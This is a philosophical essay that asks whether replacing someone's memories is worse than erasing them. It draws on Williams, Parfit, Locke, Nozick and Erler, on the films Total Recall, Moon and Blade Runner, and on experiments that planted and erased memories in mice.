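In *The Self and the Future*, Williams (1970) retells Locke's story with a machine that swaps the information in the brains of two people, A and B. Before the swap, the experimenter tells them that he will give one of the resulting people $100,000 and torture the other. He asks each to choose, selfishly, which body should get which. Suppose A asks for the money to go to B's body, but the experimenter gives it to A's body and tortures B's. The person in B's body remembers making A's choice and complains that this is what he was trying to avoid. It looks as though A changed bodies and chose wisely but was unlucky.

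Williams then retells the story from the victim's point of view. Someone who has me in his power says he will torture me tomorrow. He adds that by then I will have forgotten this warning, then that I will have forgotten everything else, then that I will have different impressions of my past. Finally, he says that these will match the past of another living person. None of this comforts me, since the torture would still hurt even if I went mad and thought I was George IV. Williams suggests that the fear rests on the principle that no psychological state I am in at the time rules out my feeling pain, except states like unconsciousness that themselves prevent it.

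He then lists six things that might happen to A before the torture, to find out where A could reasonably stop being afraid.

1. An operation gives A total amnesia.
2. A gets amnesia, and further interference changes his character.
3. A's character changes, and he acquires illusory memories that fit no actual person's life.
4. The same happens, but the new character and memories suit an actual person, B.
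5. The same happens, and the information comes from B's brain by a method that leaves B as he was.
6. The same happens, and B receives A's information in return.

Total amnesia gives A no reason to stop fearing the torture. People can wake from an accident with no memory and in great pain, and anyone would dread that. A change of character doesn't help either. A man who is afraid of heights needn't dread a mountain top if someone will cure him first, but torture hurts people of any character. The fictitious memories add to A's fear, because he will be deluded as well as in pain.

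When A's new memories match B's life, the only thing added is that they resemble a real person's life. Williams regards this as a purely external fact, which can't affect whether A feels the pain. When the memories come from B's brain, B is their cause as well as their model. But if A could reasonably fear pain that follows a change in his memories, how that change came about should not matter. B is also still there, unaltered, so nobody can say that the man in pain is B.

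The last case is the exchange, which is the machine story again. The same things happen to A's body as when the experimenter only copied B, and the only difference is what happens to B's body. A follower of Locke will say this difference matters because A is now in B's body. Williams replies that the man in pain is exactly alike in both cases, so if he isn't A after the exchange, he wasn't A after the copying. In that case A had already ceased to exist, since nobody else could have been him. But it is hard to believe that amnesia ended him, and odd to think that he survives invented memories but not memories that match someone else's.

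Williams finds both tellings convincing and says he doesn't know which option A should choose. He tentatively advises a selfish A to direct the pain to B's body, though he warns that this would be a risk.

### Where the films fall on the series

Hauser's conversion into Quaid matches the case of fictitious memories, since he gets a new character and memories of a marriage that never happened. On Williams's argument, Quaid is still Hauser, so Hauser should have feared every blow Quaid would take. He doesn't seem to have. In his second recording he thanks Quaid for not getting himself killed and says that the body is his and he wants it back, as if Quaid were someone else who had borrowed it.

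Melina's reprogramming in Total Recall would have changed her character, though it is unclear how much memory she would have lost. Rekall erases Quaid's memory of his visit, which is far short of total amnesia. It resembles the first step in Bernard Williams's torture thought experiment, in which the victim forgets only the warning that he will be tortured. None of the films shows two people exchanging memories and character.

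Rachael and the Sams seem closest to Williams's case in which B's memories are copied into A, because the copying leaves the niece and the original Sam unchanged. But their cases have no A, since nobody exists before a clone first wakes who could look ahead and be afraid. Lunar Industries would have produced a real example of Williams's case if it had hired ordinary miners and overwritten each one's memories with Sam Bell's. By Williams's reasoning, a miner who knew this was coming would have had good reason to fear the rover crash.

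Williams doesn't consider a case like restoring Hauser, where the new memories are modelled on those of the person who had the brain before, but his argument still applies. If Cohaagen told Quaid that he would be turned back into Hauser and then tortured, Quaid would be foolish to find the change reassuring.

However, Williams chose physical pain as his test because it depends so little on character or belief, and he accepts that other prospects work differently. I may look forward to seeing someone because of our history, but I no longer have the same reason if I won't remember that history when we meet. If Sam learned that the company would erase Tess from his memory before he reached her, he should still be afraid of breaking his leg on the journey, but he would have much less reason to be excited about arriving. So even if the series shows that the victim survives to be hurt, it doesn't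 show that everything he cared about survives with him.

### Objections to the series

One objection is that a series of changes can end a person even if no single change does. Pomona College's *Williams on Personal Identity* (2023) compares the cases to a run of colours from orange to red. Some shades in between are neither clearly orange nor clearly red, but the two ends are still different colours. In the same way, A could be clearly alive after amnesia, clearly gone after the exchange, and neither clearly alive nor clearly gone at some point in between.

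Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare describe how Derek Parfit developed this reply to Williams with his own series of gradual changes. In the Physical Spectrum, surgeons replace 1 per cent of someone's brain, then 2 per cent, and so on up to 100, while his psychology stays continuous. If small steps never end a person, he survives with none of his original brain, so the argument that seemed to favour the body now counts against it. In the Combined Spectrum, a person's mind and body both change gradually until the result is the film star Greta Garbo. Parfit thinks the original person would obviously not be Garbo. Reasoning by small steps implies that he would be, so it can't be reliable.

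According to the slides, vagueness may also be the wrong diagnosis of Williams, because none of his six cases seems borderline. This is fair for the early cases. Most people who imagine waking up in agony with no memory judge directly that they would be the one in agony. The later cases depend much more on the claim that each addition is irrelevant, so there the vagueness objection does weaken his argument.

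Williams answers that a borderline case would not help A. If I know that one of five people will get hurt, my fear is mixed with hope, but the victim will turn out either to be me or not. If I dread something without knowing what it is, I at least know that it will happen to me. But if it is undecidable whether the person in pain will be me, I can't half-expect the pain, because I can't imagine it from the inside without assuming that the person will be me, and I can't refuse to imagine it without assuming that the person won't. Other notes for the same course (Pomona College, 2023) make a similar argument that it can't be indeterminate whether I am seeing a white room, so it can't be indeterminate whether I am the person who sees it.

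Parfit thinks such questions can be empty. Suppose a club stops meeting, and years later some of its members start one with the same name and rules. If the old rules say nothing about revival, there may be no answer to whether it is the same club, even though we know everything that happened. Parfit thinks the question "Am I about to die?" could be empty in the same way. He admits that this is hard to believe about oneself, and Williams describes very well why. But this difficulty may only show that people imagine their futures on a false assumption.

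The fear itself may also be poor evidence. Ninan (2021), in *Williams on the Self and the Future*, adds another version of the machine story. The torturer says that I will wake in a strange body with my memories and character intact, and that he will torture me there. I am just as frightened as before. So whether I fear for my old body or for the person with my memories depends on which one he says will be me. Ninan concludes that the first-person perspective supports what Parfit calls the simple view, on which facts about bodies and minds don't settle who is who, but he does not claim that this view is true.

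Williams's torturer tells the victim who the man in pain will be by saying "you", so the victim never works it out himself. This weakens Williams's case for the body more than the vagueness objection does. In *Total Recall* Hauser also calls Quaid "you" in his recordings, but in the first he describes Quaid as his future self and in the second he treats him as a stranger.

### Degrees of connection

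Taken strictly, Locke's theory implies that a person cannot forget something they did. Parfit points out that he can't remember putting on his shirt that morning, though he certainly did. His own version avoids this problem by using overlapping chains of memories, lasting beliefs, desires and character traits, and intentions that someone later carries out. Locke denied that a person could survive complete amnesia, but Parfit's version allows it if enough of the other connections remain.

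Parfit then makes the more radical claim that what matters in survival is psychological connectedness or continuity, not identity. Connectedness comes in degrees. He imagines a scanner that copies him to Mars but damages his heart, so that he will die on Earth within days. His replica loves his wife and will look after his children and finish his book. The replica is a different person, but Parfit argues that dying and leaving this replica is about as good as ordinary survival.

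Each Sam clone is to the original Sam Bell what the replica is to Parfit, but offers him far less. The original is not dying, and a clone can't care for anyone's family from the Moon. The older clone is dying, and the newer one is an even weaker successor to him. The newer clone shares the implanted past but has none of the older clone's three years of experience, including his work on his temper.

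*Williams on Personal Identity*, an MIT OpenCourseWare handout for philosophy students, doubts that people care about degrees in this way. It asks whether you would feel even slightly better about being killed if someone first moved a few of your memories into another person. Most people probably wouldn't. Parfit could answer that a few memories are only a tiny part of the connection he has in mind, and that the replica inherits everything. But if connection matters by degrees, even a tiny part should bring a little comfort, and it isn't clear that it does.

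Parfit's theory, unlike the other accounts, explains how the procedure left some of Hauser in place. Quaid keeps Hauser's skills and some of his knowledge, and he is drawn to the same woman, though it is hard to say how much of Hauser remains. One version of the theory requires continuity to have its normal cause, so radical, unwanted changes of character caused by tampering with the brain break continuity. If Hauser volunteered, as Cohaagen says, the changes were not unwanted, and his survival might depend partly on his consent.

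### What people with episodic amnesia keep

Real cases of memory loss bear on the start of Williams's series. The philosopher Carl Craver has worked with psychologists who study people with episodic amnesia. The best known was Kent Cochrane, a Canadian often called K.C. in the research. A motorcycle accident in 1981 left him unable to recall any event of his life, but he still knew many facts about himself and could play chess.

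In *Future Decision-Making without Episodic Mental Time Travel* (2012), Kwan, Craver and colleagues offered Cochrane a choice between smaller sums of money sooner and larger sums later. He couldn't imagine himself using the money or explain his preferences, but he discounted later sums at a rate within the range of healthy people, and about as consistently. In *Moral Judgment in Episodic Amnesia* (2016), Craver, Keven and colleagues gave moral dilemmas to people with damage to the hippocampus, a brain region essential for episodic memory. The patients made moral judgments, and imagining themselves vividly in a scene swayed them as it sways other people.

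Both findings count against a strict reading of Locke. Somebody who can't recall his past can still have preferences, plan around them and tell right from wrong, and his family can recognise him in what he does. But the evidence is limited, because Cochrane is one man and the groups in such studies are small. These people also kept much of their factual knowledge, so none of them had the total amnesia that Williams describes. Nor do the studies test Williams's later cases, because Cochrane's injury left a gap in his memory but gave him no false memories of another life.

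### Hauser and Quaid

If overwriting Hauser's memories ended him, it is hard to deny that restoring him would end Quaid. The restored Hauser would remember nothing of Quaid's marriage, his fight with Lori or his time with the rebels, and he would go back to serving the man Quaid is trying to overthrow. On Locke's account, Quaid would be gone and Hauser would exist again after a gap. Such a gap isn't absurd. Parfit mentions a watch that spends a month in pieces on a repairer's shelf. On one view, the watch doesn't exist during that month, but it is still the same watch when the repairer puts it back together.

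Quaid would lose much more than the weeks he has existed, though Hauser lost decades. He would also lose his false memories of a childhood and eight years of marriage, along with the loyalties and conscience that set him against Cohaagen. If the size of the psychological break ended Hauser, a break of similar size would end Quaid, despite his short existence. A few things, such as the fighting skills, would survive both procedures, so a theory that gives them enough weight could imply that neither procedure ended anyone.

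On the view that having the same living body or brain makes someone the same person, Hauser has existed throughout. He lost his memory, lived for some weeks under a delusion and is now refusing treatment. Restoring his memory would cure the delusion but erase his memory of those weeks. Forcing this on him might be wrong, but it would not kill anyone.

Quaid's refusal doesn't decide between these accounts, because he would refuse on any of them. If he is a separate person, he is fighting for his life, and if he is Hauser, he has good reason to fear a change that would turn him into someone he despises. Williams says that people reasonably dread such changes in themselves, apart from any pain that follows. Hauser's claim that the body is his doesn't decide the matter either.

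The MIT handout suggests that we should defer to people now about who they were in the past, which could give such statements some authority. This principle works for the people who come out of Williams's machine, but it fails for Quaid, because someone who controls what a man remembers also controls what he says about who he was. At the start of the film, Quaid would have sincerely said that he had been married to Lori for eight years.

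Quaid's refusal shows that there is someone who objects to the procedure. He understands what Cohaagen's technicians are about to do, has reasons against it that don't come from Hauser, and has more at stake than anyone else in the room except Melina. That gives him a claim against the procedure even if he and Hauser are the same person, because people don't lose their claims over their own minds by changing.

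Cohaagen could have returned Hauser's memories and left Quaid's in place. The man in the chair would then have remembered both lives, and Locke would count Hauser's acts as his, just as a man conscious of what Nestor did at Troy would be the same person as Nestor. Hauser's past could have come back without ending anyone, but the result would probably not have been the loyal agent Cohaagen wanted.

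### Replacement and erasure of the same extent

Suppose the Agency had taken the same memories from Hauser and put nothing in their place. The theories compare the two procedures as follows.

| What makes the person | Hauser's memories erased | Hauser's memories replaced | Hauser restored after replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| The living body or brain | Hauser survives with amnesia | Hauser survives with a delusion | Hauser regains his past and loses his weeks as Quaid |
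| Locke's consciousness of the past | Hauser ends; a new person begins with no past | Hauser ends; a new person begins with a false past | Quaid ends and Hauser returns |
| Parfit's psychological continuity | Hauser probably survives if his character and aims do | Fewer connections remain; there may be no answer | Fewer connections remain; there may be no answer |
| Nothing about body or mind settles it (the simple view) | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

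On Locke's theory, erasing Hauser's memories would end him as surely as replacing them, because he ends once the consciousness of his life is gone for good. Locke describes a mind stripped of its past as starting "a new account from a new period", so erasure also creates a second person. The false past only affects who that person takes himself to be. But if the Agency had copied a real man's memories into Hauser, Locke's theory might make the result that man, an outcome Locke relied on God to prevent.

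Parfit's theory distinguishes replacing memories from erasing them, but indirectly. Adding false memories doesn't itself remove any connection that erasure left. But a man who believes he is a construction worker with a loving wife will soon drop whatever intentions and loyalties of Hauser's survived, because they make no sense in the life he remembers. A man with amnesia has no false life for them to conflict with, and might take them up again if someone told him what they were. Replacement is therefore likely to leave less of what Parfit thinks matters, even when both procedures remove the same memories.

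Depending on the theory, either procedure may create a second person, or neither may. But replacing memories is more likely than erasing them to produce someone who doesn't want the first person back. If Hauser had woken with no memories, he would probably have asked the Agency to restore them, and he would have lost only his memories since waking. Quaid has a name, a remembered childhood and a cause, and he would have to give up all of them to become Hauser.

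## Is a false past worse than a missing one?

Theories of identity give only an indirect reason to think that replacing memories is worse than erasing them. Truth gives a more direct one. If the Agency had simply erased Hauser's memories, he would not have known whether he had a wife. Quaid believes that Lori is his wife, and he is wrong. As an argument, this becomes:

1. Erasing and replacing the same memories take away the same true beliefs about the past.
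2. Erasure leaves the person with no beliefs about what she lost.
3. Replacement leaves her with false beliefs about it.
4. A false belief about one's own past is worse than no belief.
5. So, other things being equal, replacement is worse than erasure.

The conclusion applies only to operations of the same size. Nobody has to think that one invented afternoon is worse than ten lost years.

There is a practical reason to think false beliefs are worse than none. A woman who knows she has forgotten something can ask about it, while a woman with a false memory thinks she already has the answer. Some philosophers add that a life based on falsehoods is worse even if the falsehoods never cause practical trouble.

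### Truthful living

Erler (2022), in *Memory Erasure and the Objection from Truthfulness*, considers people who freely choose to have painful memories erased. He leaves out coerced erasure because he thinks it is plainly wrong. He says living truthfully might mean either having accurate beliefs about one's own past and circumstances, which he calls clear-eyedness, or giving other people an accurate picture of who one is.

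People can misunderstand themselves without misleading others. A vain man, for example, may show everyone his vanity without noticing it. But we can't check everything people tell us about their lives, so someone who is wrong about her past will usually mislead others too, however sincere she is. Cohaagen relies on this in *Total Recall* when he uses Quaid, who sincerely believes what he says, to get past the rebels' psychic leader.

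Erler thinks truthful living is useful because people learn from their mistakes and need some grasp of their past to get on with others. Someone who erased her memories of being bullied would also lose a motive for opposing bullying. Truthful living may also be good for its own sake, either because it is part of what makes a life go well for the person living it, or because it makes a life more admirable without making it better for her. The older Sam in *Moon* has suffered a harm he can't feel only if the first of these is true.

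Erler says these worries apply even more strongly when someone combines erasure with false memories. He borrows an example from the philosopher Walter Glannon, in which a young scientist makes a serious factual error in a conference talk and can't answer the experts who point it out. If the scientist erases the memory, he loses evidence that he needs to prepare better. If he replaces it with a memory of success, he may also behave as though the talk had gone well, and colleagues who were there may conclude that he doesn't understand the standards of his field.

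Erler doesn't think the value of truth settles every case. He says the scientist would do better to keep the memory but wouldn't necessarily act wrongly by erasing it once. An accurate memory also doesn't guarantee that people will see themselves clearly. The scientist might remember the talk perfectly, wrongly decide he has no talent, and leave research for a clerical job.

He also allows that someone who adds a false memory without erasing anything need not live untruthfully, as long as she remembers the procedure and can tell that the memory is fictional. So an implant makes someone believe something false only if she takes it for her own past. The same is true of replacement. If Hauser had woken with Quaid's memories and been told exactly what they were, he would have known as little about his past as an amnesiac, but he wouldn't have believed the marriage was real.

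K's story in *Blade Runner 2049* shows that a disclosure has to be more specific than "this is an implant". K knew his memory of the wooden horse was an implant and still misread it twice. To avoid both mistakes, he would have needed to know which memory was implanted, whether the event happened, and to whom.

### The experience machine

The philosopher Robert Nozick made the best-known argument that people care about more than how their lives feel. In *The Experience Machine*, Nozick (1974) imagines scientists who can stimulate your brain so that you seem to be writing a great novel or making a friend while you float in a tank. You choose two years of experiences at a time, and while you are in the tank you don't know it. He thinks we wouldn't plug in, because we want to do things and be a certain kind of person, not just feel as if we do and are. In a 1989 version, the choice is for life.

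Nozick also describes a man whose friends only pretend to admire his work, whose wife is secretly unfaithful and whose children detest him. The man never finds out and is happy. Few of us would wish this life on our children, and Nozick thinks this is because the man wants his family to really love him, not just to enjoy feeling loved. Quaid is in a similar position at the start of *Total Recall*, where his wife's job is to watch him.

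The machine also alters users' memories. In the 1989 version, users forget that they chose to enter, so that knowing this won't spoil their pleasure. The philosopher Christopher Belshaw suspects that the machine would have to erase much more to be convincing. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, he points out that someone who remembers being nothing special would find it odd to be suddenly rivalling Proust.

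Most people agree with Nozick when they hear his version of the experience machine. Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, gave the 1974 version to first-year marketing and philosophy students, and 66 of 79 (84 per cent) preferred reality. Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven found a smaller majority of 71 per cent with a shorter version.

But people answer differently when the question changes. Felipe De Brigard asked people to imagine learning that they were already in the machine and could leave. When the real life waiting for them was in a prison, only 3 of 24 chose reality, though the prison and the small group exaggerate the effect. Still, De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, argues that people may refuse to plug in because they prefer to leave things as they are and dislike risk, rather than because they value reality. To reduce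 the preference for leaving things as they are, Weijers asked students to choose for a stranger who had already spent half his life in a machine, and 55 per cent chose the machine. He concludes that these answers neither refute nor support the view that only experiences matter.

A preference for the life one already has isn't always a bias, though. *Experience machine experiments* discusses Basil Smith's suggestion that people want to keep their existing relationships, which may be rational. Quaid is in the position of De Brigard's volunteers, since he is already living on a false past when Cohaagen offers him the true one. His wish to stay as he is doesn't show that he is indifferent to truth, since he would also lose his cause and the woman he loves.

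Another way to avoid the bias is to compare two lives that feel exactly the same, only one of which is real. In the philosopher Shelly Kagan's example, one businessman is happy because his family loves him and his colleagues respect him, and another is equally happy because his family and colleagues successfully pretend to. Most readers think the deceived man's life is worse. When Richard Rowland tested such a comparison, more than 90 per cent of people favoured the real life, but he didn't let them answer that the lives were equally good. The philosophers Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer suspect that people prefer the real life because it does other people more good.

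Hindriks and Douven also replaced the machine with a pill that makes people feel wonderful but doesn't change how they perceive the world. Acceptance rose from 29 to 53 per cent. People may therefore mind false beliefs more than unwarranted good feelings, although a pill is also more familiar than a tank.

These studies give moderate support to the claim that a false belief about one's life is worse than a true one. They provide much less evidence on whether it is worse than no belief, because none of them offered people a choice between a false past and a missing one. Nozick's later account doesn't settle that question either. He says we value an actual connection with reality, beyond having true beliefs. Someone who has lost her memories of her marriage has lost part of her connection with it, even if she has no false beliefs about it.

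### Ten episodes in a year

Suppose a woman called Ruth experiences ten important events in a year. In March she catches her brother stealing from her bank account. In June she has a severe reaction to penicillin. In October she gives a talk with a serious error in it. Someone then erases her memories of only these three events. There are four ways this could go.

- Ruth notices the gap. She knows that three important episodes are missing but not what they were.
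- Ruth doesn't notice the gap, and nobody mentions it.
- Ruth receives three fabrications. She remembers her brother looking after her account honestly in March, penicillin curing an infection in June, and a successful talk in October.
- Ruth receives three accurate reports from people who were there, and knows that they are reports.

Accurate reports add nothing false, so they are not a replacement in the strict sense. They are close to partial erasure, in which a person loses the memory of experiencing a painful event but still knows the facts. Erler prefers this to complete erasure.

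| What happens | Episodes she has true beliefs about | Episodes she knows nothing about | False memories | Wrong conclusions she may draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noticed gap | 7 | 3 | 0 | Bad guesses about what she lost |
| Unnoticed gap | 7 | 3 | 0 | That only seven important things happened; that she can trust her brother with money; that penicillin is safe for her; that her talk needs no correction |
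| Three fabrications | 7 | 3 | 3 | That she can trust her brother with money, with evidence; that penicillin has worked for her; that her talk went well |
| Three accurate reports | 10 | 0 | 0 | Few, unless she mistakes a report for a memory |

The noticed and unnoticed gaps involve the same number of true beliefs, missing episodes and false memories, but they are very different to live with. If a doctor asks about allergies, the Ruth who noticed the gap can say her memory of the year is incomplete and ask him to check her records. The Ruth who didn't notice it says she has no allergies. She has no false memory of penicillin, but she would expect to remember a severe reaction, so she reasonably concludes she never had one.

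So an unnoticed gap also produces false beliefs. Erasure leaves only ignorance at first, but as soon as Ruth has to answer a question about her past, she treats the absence of a memory as evidence that nothing happened, as everybody does.

The fabrications lead Ruth to the same practical mistakes about her brother, the penicillin and the talk. If we count only those mistakes, the fabrications are hardly worse than an unnoticed gap. She even believes correctly, though only by luck, that the year contained ten important episodes.

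The difference appears when someone tries to correct her. If the doctor finds a record of the reaction in June, a Ruth with an unnoticed gap will be surprised but will probably believe it, because she remembers nothing that contradicts it. A Ruth with a fabricated memory clearly remembers taking penicillin in June and getting better. She has to decide whether to trust the record or her memory, and she may well tell the doctor that he has the wrong patient. The fabrication can also lead to other mistakes, since remembering her brother as honest gives her a reason to let him access more of her money. This is the best reason to think that false memories are worse than unnoticed gaps, but its strength depends on how readily people give up planted memories when they learn the truth, which we can only find out through experiments.

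A false memory can also be better than a gap, because it may still contain the truth that someone needs. Suppose Ruth is allergic to penicillin, and her implanted memory is of a severe reaction to it in August, in a different hospital. The episode never happened as she remembers it, but she will rightly tell every doctor to avoid penicillin. With an unnoticed gap, she might take it and die.

Accurate reports give the best count, ten true beliefs, but Ruth has still lost something. She knows that she caught her brother stealing but can't recall how he looked when she confronted him. The reports also have to come without vivid images. With them, she would believe three truths about her year but falsely believe that she remembered them, and most of the details would be made up.

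Counting episodes treats them as equally important, which they aren't. One fabrication about penicillin could do more damage than three gaps about holidays.

### Gaps that people notice

Ruth can lose three episodes without noticing, but Hauser could not have lost his whole life that way. A man who wakes up not knowing his name or where he lives knows that something is wrong and starts asking questions. A large erasure is therefore hard to conceal without false memories, and Cohaagen needed them partly to stop Quaid from looking for Hauser. The argument from truth is strongest at this scale, because the realistic comparison is between a gap the person knows about and a false life she has no reason to question.

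Rekall's small erasure falls somewhere in between, because Quaid notices that something is missing but has no idea what it was.

Erler expects people to look into gaps they notice in their memory. If they remember having something erased, they will want to know what it was, and many will eventually ask the clinic or their friends. A clinic could prevent this by also erasing the memory of the procedure and blaming the missing time on a general anaesthetic. Erler finds that ethically questionable, even if the patient agreed to it beforehand, because it would deceive her permanently. He adds that it might not work, because in a society where anyone could buy an erasure, people would have reason to suspect that they had bought one and forgotten.

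The anaesthetic story, like GERTY's story about the crash in *Moon*, gives someone a false belief without implanting a memory. Erasing a memory and lying to hide the gap can mislead a person almost as much as replacing the memory, although a lie is easier to doubt than one's own memory.

### Memory that is already wrong

Everything so far assumes that Ruth's seven untouched memories are accurate, but some philosophers and psychologists doubt that ordinary memories are accurate. Nada Gligorov cites evidence that suggestive questions, stereotypes and later information distort what people remember, and wonders whether memory is ever a truthful record. Marijn Kroes and Rain Livoja write that people accurately remember only around 30 per cent of distressing events such as the 9/11 attacks. If our memories are already largely false, a sceptic may say, we lose little truth by exchanging one for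 a more pleasant one.

Erler replies partly with figures on how accurate memory is. The psychologists Ulric Neisser and Nicole Harsch asked people how they had heard about the explosion of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, first shortly afterwards and again two and a half years later. The later accounts averaged 2.95 out of 7 for accuracy, or about 42 per cent. A study of memories of 9/11 found about 70 per cent accuracy after three years. When Nicholas Diamond and colleagues surveyed memory researchers, the median guess was that, after 48 hours, people get 40 per cent of a real experience right, but the team's own results suggested that this was too pessimistic.

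He also thinks that sceptics misread such figures. People remember the gist of events better than the particulars, so an average of 42 per cent probably means that all ten of Ruth's memories are right in outline and wrong in many details, not that four are true and six are false. The gist usually matters more for truthful living. The scientist needs to remember that he made a bad mistake in public, not who was sitting in the front row. New memories are also more accurate than old ones, so someone who has a memory erased soon after the event would usually lose a fairly good record of it.

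This answers the sceptic in most cases, but not all. Erler concedes that some people in the Challenger study were almost completely wrong about how they had heard the news, so even the gist of their memories was wrong. He suggests that anyone who wants a memory erased should first check it against other evidence, and might be relieved to learn that it was false.

Even where the sceptic is right, it doesn't follow that replacement is as good as erasure. If Ruth's memory of the talk were badly distorted, erasing it would remove some false beliefs and could leave her closer to the truth, but replacing it with an invented triumph would take her further away again. Ordinary memories go wrong too, but they start from what happened, and other people's recollections tend to correct them. A fabricated memory of a talk needn't start from any talk, and whoever ordered it chose what it contains.

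### What implanted memories make possible

The historian Alison Landsberg doesn't think a memory's truth is what matters most about it. In *Prosthetic Memory* (2004), she uses the title term for memories of events that people didn't live through, typically acquired from a film or a museum. A visitor to a Holocaust museum, for example, may come away with a personal, deeply felt memory of a past that isn't hers. Landsberg thinks such memories can create empathy between people of different classes and races, and she develops the idea partly from *Blade Runner* and *Total Recall*.

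Landsberg argues that Rachael's photograph in *Blade Runner* can't prove she had a mother, but it helps her make sense of her present life. When Rachael wonders whose piano lessons she remembers, Deckard answers only that she plays beautifully. Landsberg thinks this means it matters little who took the lessons. In *Total Recall*, Quaid learns that his identity is artificial but refuses to become Hauser again, because as Quaid he can feel for the oppressed mutants on Mars. His false identity is kinder and more responsible than the real one. Landsberg concludes that where memories come from matters less than how people can live with them. In a 2017 interview for On the Media's *What's So Bad About Being A Replicant?*, she added that in a way "all of our memories are implanted", by parents' stories, photographs and films.

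If this is right, the argument from truth is misdirected. Ruth's fabricated success might give her the confidence to become a better speaker than she would have been had she known the truth. Erler accepts that this can happen, and that a person who has erased the memory of a few failures may achieve more than one who remembers them all.

The film scholar Casper Tybjerg argues in *Refusing the Reality Pill* (2016) that Landsberg has misread both films and that they present implanted memories as sinister. In *Blade Runner*, these memories let powerful people look into Rachael's past. Roy Batty's dying speech, the one that moves audiences most, is about things he saw himself, and it would lose its force if his memories came from a standard package for soldiers. Landsberg's argument about *Total Recall* depends on Quaid's decision being real, but she doesn't mention the signs that he is dreaming.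 If he is, his crucial choice comes earlier, when he refuses Edgemar's pill and stays in a flattering fantasy while his brain suffers damage.

Tybjerg is right that Landsberg's reading depends on the adventure being real, but a film's disapproval of implants isn't evidence that they are bad for people. He makes a stronger criticism of her definition of prosthetic memories, quoting a 2007 article in which she says that people use them but never confuse them with their own experiences. The museum visitor knows that she wasn't in the camps, so she has something close to a disclosed implant, and Erler's objection to false memories doesn't apply to it. Rachael and Quaid don't know that their memories are implanted when their stories begin, so what is true of the museum visitor may not be true of them.

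Landsberg's examples from the films are also weaker than they look. Rachael can play the piano because she has the skill, and she would play just as well with no memory of lessons. Quaid's sympathy for the mutants may come from meeting them rather than from his implanted memories of a marriage and a building job. By the time he refuses to become Hauser, he knows that the Agency invented his past, so he makes the choice that Landsberg admires with a broadly accurate picture of his situation. He could hardly have made that choice while he still believed in the marriage, because he would not have known that he had been someone else.

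Whether a memory is true also often affects what it makes possible. Ruth's false memory of a successful talk may help her on stage, but her false memory of taking penicillin safely will not help her.

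## What experiments show about planted memories and undoing them

Whether Ruth is worse off with a fabricated memory than with an unnoticed gap depends partly on how readily people give up planted memories when they learn the truth. Psychologists have tested this on volunteers, though mostly with single events such as getting lost in a shop. Neuroscientists can plant and remove memories more directly, but mostly in rodents, and the memories are far simpler than those in the films.

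### False fears in mice

Ramirez, Liu and colleagues (2013), in *Creating a False Memory in the Hippocampus*, used optogenetics, a technique that controls brain cells with light. They gave mice a gene that makes recently active cells in the dentate gyrus, a part of the hippocampus, produce a light-sensitive protein. A drug in the mice's food blocked this labeling, so the team could choose when it happened.

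1. Without the drug, the mice explored a harmless box, A. The cells active there became sensitive to light.
2. The next day, with the drug in their food again, the mice went into a different box, B. The researchers gave them foot shocks there while using light to reactivate the cells from box A.
3. Over the following two days, the researchers put the mice in box A and in an unfamiliar box, C, and measured how much they froze, as frightened mice do.

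The eight mice froze in box A, where nobody had shocked them, but not in box C. Six control mice that had the same training but lacked the light-sensitive protein showed no special fear of A. In another test, eight mice could move freely between two chambers, and they avoided the one linked to the cells that the light had reactivated during the shocks.

The mice had been in box A and had received shocks, but the shocks happened somewhere else. As with Shoemaker's rolling stone, the memory was false even though both of its parts were accurate.

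The false memory also seems to have weakened a true one, although in theory insertion leaves a person's other memories alone. When the mice returned to box B, where they had been shocked, they froze less than mice trained there without the light. Ramirez and colleagues suggest that the two boxes competed for the association with the shock, or that the light disturbed the mice's perception of box B.

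The same procedure failed in CA1, a neighbouring part of the hippocampus. The sets of cells activated there by two different boxes overlapped by about 30 per cent, compared with about 1 per cent in the dentate gyrus. The team suspects that CA1 stores places more by when cells fire than by which cells fire. If so, copying a memory would require knowing more than which cells to switch on.

*Memory formation in the absence of experience* (Vetere, Tran and colleagues, 2019) describes training mice without real experiences. A mouse that smells a chemical called acetophenone while receiving shocks learns to avoid the smell. The researchers replaced the smell with light on one cluster of nerve endings that acetophenone activates, and the shock with light on a brain pathway that makes an experience unpleasant. In other mice, they instead stimulated a pathway that makes an experience rewarding. When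 the mice then chose between acetophenone and another smell, the 12 with the unpleasant training avoided acetophenone, and the 10 with the rewarding training preferred it. The effect depended on pairing the two kinds of light during training.

The team also compared these mice with others that had learned from a real smell and a real shock. During recall, activity across 18 brain regions was similar in both groups (correlation 0.77). This is limited evidence that the two kinds of memory were alike, because the correlation was just as high (0.80) between mice that had received only the smell and mice that had received only the light on the smell cluster. Stronger evidence is that both kinds of memory depended on the same part of the amygdala, a region involved in fear. *Fat sensory cues in early life program central response to food* reports a partly similar result, in which mice that received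 light on another acetophenone-sensitive cluster together with real food came to prefer acetophenone.

Quaid's wedding to Lori never happened to anyone, and neither did the smell and the shock in Vetere's experiment. But the mice learned only that a smell is good or bad. Erler calls this an implicit memory, which changes behaviour without conscious recollection, and thinks the memories in *Total Recall*, with their rich mental imagery, are a very big step beyond it. The technique is also invasive. Ramirez and colleagues injected a virus into their mice's brains and implanted optical fibres.

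The nearest human equivalent is much gentler. *Enhance, delete, incept*, a review of memory manipulation, describes an experiment in which researchers played tones to sleeping people while releasing pleasant or unpleasant smells. After waking, they sniffed more deeply at the tones that had accompanied pleasant smells. Like Rekall's customers, they had learned something in their sleep, but only a sniffing response.

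### Erasing fears

In *Manipulating Memories*, Robillard and Illes (2016) cite a 2009 experiment in which Jin-Hee Han and colleagues erased a learned fear in mice by killing particular brain cells. Erler explains that these cells contained unusually large amounts of a protein called CREB. The researchers chose the cells for their link to the memory, but destroyed cells can't be restored.

Other methods leave the cells alive. *Dentate Gyrus Engrams in Fear and Reward*, a review of research on the cells that store memories, describes how Denny and colleagues weakened a mouse's fear by using light to inhibit those cells while the mouse recalled the event. Erler mentions researchers who switched off a fear memory in rats and could reverse the effect. Guskjolen and colleagues used light to bring back memories that adult mice had formed in infancy and lost, so even ordinary forgetting may leave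 part of a memory behind. These mice are a little like Quaid, whose memories of being Hauser still exist although he can't recall them.

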